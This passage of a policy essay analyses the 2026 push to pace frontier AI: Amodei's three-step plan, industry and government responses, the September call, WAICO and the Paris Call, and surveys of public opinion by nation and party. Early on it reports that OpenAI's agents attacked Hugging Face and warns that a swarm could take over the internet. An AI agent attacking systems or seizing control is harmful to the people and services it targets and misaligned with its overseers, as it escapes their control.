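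Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further by saying that the slowdown had become necessary. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Two developments changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

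1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors may coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

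Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman and Musk had publicly agreed within a day, and that Altman promised OpenAI would also accept evaluators. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) also named the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, a day after Trump had rejected international control of AI there. Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and dangers, and for secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings. Amodei wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Roytburg noted that Altman also told the council that OpenAI had slowed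 its development before and would do so again, which weakens the usual claim that no company can leave the race.

Industry leaders disagreed with one another. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) quoted Huang, who heads the chipmaker, as wanting AI developed "as fast as we can". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reported that he put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and thought that the executives who warned of one must have "ulterior reasons". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also disagreed with the call.

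### Do closed-model companies want rules only they can afford?

A version of Huang's suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, which customers can use but not download, and Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few rich companies. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take half a percent of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half of all revenue at one with $200 million. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the big companies don't need to capture the regulators because they write the rules themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

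Amodei has responded to the point about cost by asking for rules that exempt smaller companies that do not build frontier models (Frazier, 2026, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). This would protect start-ups, but they are not Anthropic's main competitors. A developer of open models near the frontier would still face the rules, and might be unable to comply however much it spent, because it cannot recall its models. The exemption is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it first appears.

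The idea that Anthropic wanted to freeze its lead doesn't explain why Altman and Musk supported a slowdown. If a slowdown protects the leader, they should have objected, and if it helps the others catch up, Amodei should not have proposed it. One could find a selfish motive for each of them, but a theory that accounts for support from both the leader and its pursuers predicts very little.

A better selfish explanation is that a joint slowdown would save all the developers money. Each spends enormous sums on chips and data centres largely because the others do, so they would gain by slowing together, much as cartel members gain by jointly limiting production. Nvidia, their supplier, would lose sales, and Huang did object. But frightened developers would also ask for a joint slowdown, since stopping alone would only give a rival the lead. Amodei presents the plan as a way to do safety work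 "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The laws that AI companies accept are better evidence of whether they are acting as a cartel than what they say about each other. A cartel would rather police itself than give public officials a power they might later tighten. Amodei moved from asking for transparency to asking for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), then set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). These proposals are only modest evidence against the cartel explanation while no legislature is close to passing them. If Anthropic accepted a law that delayed one of its own releases, that would be much stronger evidence.

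Selfish motives would not make the companies' proposals bad. A government can adopt compulsory testing because it reduces the danger, and write the rules so that they don't favour the companies that suggested it.

### Which interests predict which positions

| Main interest | Example | Position one would expect | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | Nvidia | Against any joint slowdown | Against |
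| Selling closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI | For a slowdown that binds competitors too | For |
| Renting out computing power | Microsoft | Against a slowdown | Reportedly for |
| Hosting open models | Hugging Face | Against rules that favour closed models | Against concentration, but for compulsory disclosure |

The prediction works best for chips. Nvidia supplies most of the competitors, so it earns more when they all race. Yet Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that Huang had said in August that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Nvidia's business had not changed in the few weeks between his two statements. The proposal had changed from one company slowing down on its own to all of them slowing down together, which would cost a chipmaker far more.

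Microsoft's position is harder to explain. It rents out computing power, which should have put it on Nvidia's side, but it also has a large stake in OpenAI, so its interests conflict. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, as one would expect from a host of open models. But he also suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did in an incident. Hugging Face had just been the victim of an incident, and that experience may have influenced him as much as his business interests did.

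Industrial interest can still explain the American position, but through expected growth rather than lobbying. Trump told the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". A president who counts on that growth may protect the industry from rules its own executives request. Because the executives disagreed, he could also choose which of them to hear. He had other reasons to ignore Amodei, whose company was already in conflict with the administration. In Europe in 2023, Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted the same thing, and their governments had no domestic rival of comparable standing to cite against them.

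The White House accord of late September was acceptable to both sides of the American industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation. Amodei called it "a start", David Sacks treated it as settling the matter, and Huang, who sat beside Trump, said that companies earn trust through safety.

Trump's accord closely resembles in form the paper that France, Germany and Italy wrote in 2023. Both relied on companies to keep their own commitments, without penalties, and both left open stricter rules later. The governments had different regulatory traditions, but all wanted to protect an industry. The European proposal did not become law because the European Parliament could refuse it, whereas Trump's accord needed no legislature's consent.

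## Which other governments ask for binding limits

The White House accord depends on six American companies keeping their promises. Leaders from 20 countries had called for mandatory tests eight days before the accord was published, going by the date in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). None of those countries hosts a developer that rivals the leading American and Chinese ones, so the limits would fall mostly on other countries' companies. Comparing these governments with those that joined two other initiatives in late 2026 gives a rough test of whether a country's moral tradition or its place in the AI industry better predicts what it supports.

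### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the call for control of frontier AI on 21 September. Støre had explained his alarm five days earlier, after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned about the pace of development. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

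The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland has three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
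3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

No government took on a legal duty by signing, as the Turkish-language magazine Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) points out. The drafters also directed their request for mandatory tests at companies and did not specify who would enforce them. Stubb was firmer about the international body than the text he signed, urging UN members to act to create such institutions in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

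Press reports give different numbers of signatories. The launch list has 22 names, but two are from Finland and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21. Perspektif reported that the Norwegian government's list had grown to 26 by 25 September. France, absent at the launch, had joined on 23 September. The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland had still not signed.

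### China's organisation

Two months earlier, on 16 July, 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founders want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds joint research and more equal access to the technology.

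WAICO has a firmer legal form than the September call because it rests on an agreement between states, but its functions do not include compulsory tests or limits on what a company may release. Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A government that mainly wants cheaper access to AI has good reason to join. Common standards could still restrict developers later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) leaves open whether members will shape those standards together or adopt Chinese ones.

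Eight more countries had joined by early August, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. The United States, India, Japan and every member of the European Union stayed out.

According to an analysis from the Hungarian university Ludovika, much of WAICO's membership reflects governments' own interests, and Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice but to join because they owe China a great deal for infrastructure. Debt may explain why Kenya joined, but it did not stop Kenya from signing the September call. Kazakhstan and South Africa also joined WAICO and signed the call. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in Shanghai in July, then in September signed the call for tests that would apply to Chinese companies too. The two groups are therefore not rival blocs, at least for these three governments.

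### The Paris Call

France organised the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups, and was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is dated the next day and lists nine states and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer listed. The Dutch copy also adds "verification" to the subjects on which the signatories want immediate results.

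The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyber, biological and other misuse as well as loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models, even during training and internal use. Governments offered confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

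Some of these promises are more specific than the September call, but the Paris text is less binding. Its signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which means little in a country that has none. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help, but the text does not propose an international institution or set any deadlines. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

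The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI, though all four had signed the White House accord. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

Britain's signature is the most informative because Britain had made the same choice as the United States on all five texts in the signing table, but did not do so here. Three days later it also agreed with Norway to work together on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A government indifferent to the danger would probably have done neither, so Britain may have stayed out of the September call because it objected to mandatory testing or an international body. It may also have found the Paris text easier to sign because leading American companies were signing it too.

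### Sorting the members

The next table sorts the 20 countries on the September launch list, WAICO's 29 founders and the nine states on the later Paris list. Religion means a country's largest faith, or its historical one if most people are no longer religious. Income groups are the World Bank's from mid-2025. The table counts Russia as Asian, as SESEC's list does.

| | September call | WAICO | Paris Call |
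|---|---|---|---|
| **Region** | | | |
| Europe | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Africa | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Americas | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Oceania | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Main tradition** | | | |
| Christian | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Muslim | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Buddhist or other East Asian | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Other features** | | | |
| High income | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| Member of NATO | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Hosts a leading developer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

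In the last row, only the United States and China count as hosts. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but both are well behind the leading AI companies. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner.

The Paris Call adds little to the comparison because all six of its first states had already endorsed the September call. Comparing the September call with WAICO is more useful. Three countries joined both, 17 joined only the September call, and 26 joined only WAICO. For the countries that joined only one, a simple rule can predict which, and the exceptions show how well the rule fits.

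| Countries that the rule assigns to the September call | Exceptions out of 43 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 4 | Moldova, Türkiye, Oman, Russia |
| Western countries (Catholic or Protestant Europe, Canada, Australia) | 5 | Bahrain, Moldova, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| NATO members | 6 | Australia, Bahrain, Ireland, Moldova, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
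| European countries | 8 | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, Belarus, Serbia |
| Christian countries | 17 | Four September signatories and 13 WAICO founders |
| Countries without a leading developer | 25 | Every WAICO-only founder except China |

Knowing each country's broad religious tradition does not improve the guesses. Guessing by religion gives 17 mistakes, the same number as guessing WAICO for every country. Christianity is the main tradition of Norway and Germany, but also of Brazil, Zambia and Belarus.

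A narrower cultural category, Western countries, fits much better. Twelve of the September signatories are Western, and none of WAICO's founders are. But the category is partly political, because it leaves out Latin America even though that region is mostly Catholic, and because Western countries built most of the alliances in the table.

### Two readings of the September list

One argument for the cultural explanation is that 11 of the 20 launch signatories are European. Europeans have a reputation for regulating early, and several of the other signatories share much of Europe's legal and religious inheritance. If this explanation is right, Norway and Finland found support where people already thought it natural for public authorities to test dangerous products before they go on sale.

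One explanation is national interest. The two leading AI powers, China and the United States, are not among the governments asking for binding limits. Mandatory tests would delay both countries' models, which gives them the same reason to stay out despite their very different traditions. Norway or Kenya would gain some protection with little burden on its own industry.

Both readings leave a lot unexplained. Italy and Poland, like Spain, are rich European members of NATO with a Catholic heritage, but only Spain signed. The explanation from interest accounts for two absences but implies that every other country should sign. At launch, about 170 other UN members had not, although few had an AI company to protect. Many of these governments may have held back because they depend on American or Chinese technology and don't want to annoy their supplier, but the same dependence did not deter Kenya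 or Kazakhstan.

The rules based on income and Western heritage nearly always make the same prediction, so they cannot settle the matter. All 12 Western signatories are rich, and ten belong to NATO. The two rules disagree about only five of the 43 countries. The income rule is correct for Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the Western heritage rule is correct for Oman and Russia. Adding the eight countries that joined WAICO later makes Brunei another exception to the income rule, which leaves each rule with five exceptions.

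Even if income clearly best explained which governments ask for binding limits, the result would be hard to interpret. A rich country may worry more about attacks on its hospitals and banks, and a poor one about getting access to AI at all. Those are differences of interest, but a country's income usually changes over decades, too slowly to count as a political source.

The governments also volunteered or were invited by friendly governments. Støre was in close touch with foreign colleagues before the launch, and with little time he probably called leaders he already knew. Denmark and Iceland joined Norway and Finland on the first list, but Sweden did not. Sweden's absence is weak evidence of a cultural difference from its neighbours, especially since it had held an election eight days earlier. China likewise had a year to recruit members for WAICO after proposing it in July 2025. A government's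 absence from either list could therefore mean that it refused, had not decided or was invited late.

A better test would be to ask every government to respond to the same text at the same time, for instance through a recorded vote on a UN resolution on mandatory testing. Each state would have to support it, oppose it or abstain, and researchers could compare larger numbers of rich non-Western and poorer Western countries.

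Changes within countries are more informative for now. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy jointly resisted binding rules for foundation models. By late September 2026, Germany and France had endorsed mandatory testing, but Italy had not. Germany had a new government by then, but France had the same president and still had Mistral to protect. The change for France was in the evidence of danger, which now included the attack on Hugging Face.

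## What surveys show about nations, religions and parties

French traditions cannot explain why France changed its position on binding rules, but they might still shape what French citizens fear. If culture shapes national positions, public opinion should differ between cultures, and governments should roughly follow it. Surveys can only partly test these predictions, because most measure unease about AI in everyday life, and a person can dislike chatbots without expecting a catastrophe. Far fewer pollsters have asked about threats to humanity or about international rules.

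### Worry about AI in daily life

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, but not China. In early 2025, interviewers reached 28,333 adults outside the United States, mostly by phone or in person, and Pew surveyed 5,023 Americans that June. Pew asked how people felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". Across the 25 countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent were equally concerned and excited.

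About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. Christian heritage alone does not seem to explain the high levels of concern. The five most worried countries all share it, but so do most of the other European countries in the survey, where fewer people were mainly concerned.

Ipsos, a polling company, asks instead whether products and services that use AI make people nervous or excited. Its 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* links excitement to a country's economic outlook, which can change much faster than a moral tradition. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in the 2026 survey, 62 percent of Britons were nervous, compared with a 32-country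 average of 50 percent, and only 29 percent were excited.

These figures are a poor guide to beliefs about catastrophic risk. Italians were among the most concerned in Pew's survey, but a year later they were, on average, the least convinced of nine publics that AI could threaten humanity.

### Belief that AI could threaten humanity

That second result comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which used an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, from January to March 2026. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The statements included "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity" and "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives". The last column of the table gives the average rating for four statements about AI's benefits, such as economic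 growth.

| Country | Existential threat | Loss of control over our lives | Benefits of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | 5.31 | 4.25 |
| Britain | 5.60 | 5.34 | 4.37 |
| United States | 5.59 | 5.27 | 4.55 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 4.74 | 4.11 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.19 | 4.69 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.11 | 5.00 |
| Germany | 5.03 | 5.05 | 4.25 |
| China | 4.89 | 4.20 | 5.24 |
| Italy | 4.85 | 5.12 | 4.45 |

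The public in every country surveyed leaned toward agreeing with both warnings. When the variance is split as it was for the signing record, differences between national averages account for about 4 percent of the variation in answers on existential threat and about 5 percent on loss of control. The rest is variation among people in the same country. Some of that is noise, because people answer such questions carelessly or change their minds, so national differences matter somewhat more than these percentages suggest. Still, you can't predict much about a person's answers from knowing that they are French or Chinese.

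Religious heritage doesn't explain the differences between countries any better. France and Italy, both historically Catholic, have the highest and lowest averages on existential threat. On loss of control, the three historically Catholic countries are close together, but historically Protestant Finland and Britain are far apart.

China and Taiwan are the most useful pair to compare, because they share a written language and much of their philosophical tradition but have very different governments. Taiwan is closer to the United States than to China on both warnings. A shared Confucian outlook therefore can't explain why people in China worry less, unless something else has weakened its effect in Taiwan. But China and Taiwan have the two highest averages on the benefits of AI. This could reflect cultural similarity or economic interest, since China has a large AI industry and Taiwan makes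 many of the world's advanced chips.

### Why national averages are hard to compare

Translation may explain much of the ranking on existential threat. In the English, French, Spanish and Finnish versions, unchecked AI *could* or *can* pose "existential" threats, and the five countries that used these versions have the five highest averages. In the German version, it *will* pose one, which is harder to agree with. The Italian and Chinese versions refer to threats to human survival, which may sound more literal than "existential". These differences weaken the comparison between Italy and France, but not the one between China and Taiwan, whose versions are almost identical apart from the script.

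People also differ in how readily they agree with survey statements, whatever the statements say. This may be why Taiwanese respondents gave an average of 5.31 to opposing expansionist states even with military force and 5.48 to the conflicting statement that force is never justified. Chinese respondents agreed strongly with most of the survey's statements about AI's benefits, military strength and international order. A habit of agreeing would have raised their answers on AI risk too, so it cannot explain why those answers were low.

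Jungherr and colleagues tested whether people in different countries understood their six questions on military AI in the same way. The answers met the standard for comparing national averages only when the researchers separated lethal from non-lethal uses. The researchers did not test the statement about existential threat this way, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

The respondents were internet users who had joined a panel and received points for taking part. Ipsos set quotas for age, sex and region, and removed more than 1,600 people who answered too fast, gave the same answer throughout or failed attention checks. These steps improve the quality of the answers, but the sample still leaves out people who are offline, whose views of AI may differ.

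The Chinese results are also harder to interpret because respondents may have answered cautiously. They gave their own country an average of 6.17 out of 7 for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans gave theirs 4.64. The Chinese answers may be sincere, but people who doubt that a survey is anonymous have reason to sound patriotic, and perhaps hopeful about a technology the state promotes. The survey also asked Chinese respondents whether AI would help parties manipulate voters, which means something different in a one-party state, so its combined score for AI risk is less comparable across countries than the single statements in the table.

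### Support for international rules

Fear of AI does not necessarily make people want restraint. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that some of these people may regard military AI as a strategic necessity.

The best evidence on public views of AI regulation in both China and the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they used an online panel to survey 14,239 people in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. They first asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States. It was lowest in India and South Africa, but still substantial.

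They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two imaginary proposals whose features vary. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. The features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate each one's effect on the choice. Across all seven countries, aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature.

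| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
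| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No significant preference | Governments | National |

In the last column, countries' answers match their place in the AI industry more closely than their culture. The British share more traditions with Americans than with Brazilians or Indians, yet people in Britain, Brazil and India all preferred international rules. Only people in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with findings that attitudes to trade follow a country's competitive position. They suggest a similar explanation for the weak preference for safety in China and India, where people may put more weight on growth. These explanations are plausible but hard to test with only seven countries.

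The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war. Someone who wants national rules for hiring software might still want a treaty on models that can design pathogens. Support for international rules was stronger for military AI than for the other two.

An older survey dealt more directly with limits on AI, but it covered only students at elite Chinese universities. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that 35 percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems and 43 percent opposed it. In an American YouGov poll with the same question, around 60 percent were in favour. The gap is large, but it is between a narrow group of young, educated people and a whole population. In a discussion of the student survey, one of the researchers acknowledged that the students answered anonymously but gave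 their WeChat IDs so they could be paid, and recalled that they seemed amused rather than worried.

None of these surveys asked representative samples in both countries whether they would accept a binding international limit on frontier models. Jungherr and colleagues asked both publics about the danger, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked both about the level of regulation. Combining the two results would mean assuming that people had catastrophe in mind when they answered Lundgren and Tallberg's question, and nothing in that experiment prompted them to think of it.

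### Testing cultural values directly

To separate the effect of culture from the effects of wealth, government and industry, researchers have to measure people's values or beliefs and test whether these predict their survey answers after accounting for the other factors.

Ge and colleagues (2024) asked what people want from an ideal AI. They started from a theory in cultural psychology that some cultures encourage people to see themselves as independent of their surroundings and others as connected to them. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it. African American respondents resembled both groups in some ways, so the differences did not simply follow nationality.

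This is good evidence that culture affects how people imagine living with AI. It also fits China's low score on losing control over our lives, though not Taiwan's much higher one. It is weaker evidence about views of catastrophic risk, since a person can want a warm relationship with a household assistant and also want governments to test models that can attack power grids.

Lundgren and Tallberg predicted support for regulating AI with a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Support rose with age, education, income, knowledge of AI and the belief that AI is risky. Left-right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology companies made no significant difference. The regression compared people within the same country, so it could not explain differences between countries. Neither this regression nor the main models of support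 for military AI in *Beyond Killer Robots* included religion or cultural values.

A better test would survey people about catastrophic risk specifically and put religious practice, values, income, trust in government and experience of AI into the same regression. It would also need many countries, because with only seven or nine, researchers cannot separate the effect of a Confucian heritage from that of a chip industry. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covered 47 countries, which is closer to the number needed.

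### Democrats and Republicans

In the United States, Republicans and Democrats agree more about the danger of AI than about foreign policy. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found almost no difference between the parties in general concern. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in which large majorities of both parties put protecting the public ahead of innovation. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reported a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8 and favored a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. The Miami Herald published that poll's results by party for a question about a formal review process for AI models.

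Larger gaps appear when questions concern other countries or the government's performance. Pew Research Center (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026) asked how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. Gallup and the think tank SCSP asked whether the country should develop AI with allies. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* relays a finding on whether the government has done enough to regulate AI.

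| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 | Balara |
| Formally review AI models | 76% | 64% | 12 | Miami Herald |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI | 36% | 54% | 18 | Anderson and Bishop |
| American leadership is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% | 20 | Pew Research Center |
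| Coordinate regulation with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 | Balara |
| Trust the European Union to regulate AI | 54% | about 33% | about 21 | Anderson and Bishop |
| The government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 | ScienceBlog |
| Work with a larger group of allies | 58% | 30% | 28 | Gallup |

The gap on cooperation depends partly on the options each poll offered. The Fox News poll offered only coordinating with other countries or acting independently, and about 60 percent of Republicans chose acting independently. Gallup also offered working with a small group of allies, and only 19 percent of Republicans then wanted to work alone. Many Republicans apparently object more to broad cooperation, such as through a UN institution, than to cooperation itself.

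This may also explain why Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of ideology while American polls find an effect of party. In their experiment, people who favoured international cooperation on global problems, even if it meant giving up some sovereignty, were more likely to choose international rules. In the United States, the parties disagree about such cooperation, and the disagreement seems to extend to AI.

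It is harder to say whether the party gap has grown since 2025. The gap in general concern had nearly disappeared by June 2025, when 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were mainly concerned. In 2023 the figures were 59 and 46 percent, the opposite of what current party positions would suggest. Pew Research Center (2026) put the national figure at 52 percent in June 2026, two points higher than a year earlier, but a national figure cannot show whether the parties have moved apart again. The other questions in the table are worded too differently to form a trend.

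These changes partly fit the idea that voters follow their leaders. Republicans became less worried as their party returned to power, and people may trust regulators more when their own side appoints them. In many other countries, Pew found that trust in the country's regulation of AI was similarly linked to party or support for the governing coalition. But the largest rise in Democratic concern, from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, happened under a Democratic president. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a more likely cause of that rise than anything party leaders did.

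General concern about AI varies far more between countries than between American parties. South Korea, the least worried of the 25 countries in Pew's survey, is over 30 points below the most worried countries, while the American parties are one point apart. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the extremes among 25 countries will usually be further apart than two parties. The national differences also may not be cultural. The parties differ widely on international cooperation, but the national and partisan figures on that issue come from different questions and cannot be compared directly.

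### Where governments and their publics part ways

Public fear of AI does not predict which governments asked for mandatory testing in September 2026. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed nine publics. The four whose governments endorsed the call (Finland, France, Germany and Spain) averaged 5.4 on existential threat, against 5.2 for Britain, China, Italy and the United States, whose governments had not endorsed it. People in Britain and the United States were slightly more worried than even the Finns. The surveys took place several months before the call, but opinion would have had to change very unevenly across countries to reverse the comparison.

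The American government also differs from its voters on safety. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Sixty-four percent of Republicans supported a formal review of models, while their president opposed legislation. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that, among the major powers, the United States has the approach that fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans.

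If people in several countries want roughly the same thing but their governments do different things, that counts against the simplest cultural explanation, in which a government expresses the outlook of its people. Political factors such as party coalitions, rivalry and lobbying could come between opinion and policy. Voters may also care too little about AI to punish a government that ignores them. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that in a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years.

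In a sample pooled from seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. This looks more like a difference of social position than of national tradition, so it gives little support to a cultural explanation based on the outlook of officials and executives instead of the public.

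The governments of the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, are much closer to their publics on international authority. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones, so neither government faces strong public pressure to accept limits from abroad. This agreement could mean that both governments reflect lasting national attitudes. It could equally mean that citizens have absorbed years of talk about an AI race, or have noticed what their countries stand to lose. Because the surveys recorded opinions at one moment, they may not show whether those opinions came from party leaders, economic hopes or old values.

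## Whether political explanations hide cultural differences

When a poll shows Republicans and Democrats disagreeing about whether to regulate AI with other countries, the disagreement may have a cultural cause. People may join a party because of what they already believe about liberty, authority and fairness, and they may have learned those beliefs from their parents. If so, an election decides which culture governs, and a purely political explanation of the disagreement leaves out the culture that produced it.

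A defender of the cultural explanation can accept the whole record since Bletchley and still object that culture may lie behind the political causes. Culture could sort people into parties, limit which arguments a leader can use, determine how bad a defeat would be, or lead governments to interpret the same signed text differently.

### Parties as cultural groups

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky supplied the theory behind this argument in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They thought people pay attention to the dangers that help them defend the kind of society they want, and overlook other dangers.

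In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan explains how the theory classifies these preferences along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on each other, and "grid" is how far rank, sex or age determines what a person may do. Individualists like commerce and tend to dismiss warnings that would justify restricting it. Egalitarians who value solidarity see commerce as a source of injustice and readily believe it is dangerous. Hierarchists, who value rank, hear such warnings as accusations against the people in charge.

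Applying this to AI policy also requires assuming that people with the same outlook belong to the same party, and that the party acts on that outlook in office. Policy could then change suddenly even though culture changes slowly, because control of the government would pass from one culture to another.

The best evidence comes from experiments. In one that Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published in 2011, about 1,500 American adults read about a fictional scientist with excellent credentials. The researchers randomly varied whether he called climate change a serious danger or said the evidence was inconclusive, then asked whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When he warned of danger, 88 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian views said he was, compared with 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist views. When he expressed doubt,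 the second group trusted him more than the first did. If people judge AI experts the same way, a famous scientist's warning about loss of control could persuade one party and put off the other.

Critics have questioned how researchers measure these outlooks. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's student, built the first questionnaires, with a separate scale for each outlook, but many people scored high on outlooks that should exclude each other. Kahan replaced them with two scales, one for each dimension, whose items are more consistent with each other. But one item reads "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money." That is close to a party's position, so it is unsurprising that it predicts views on regulation.

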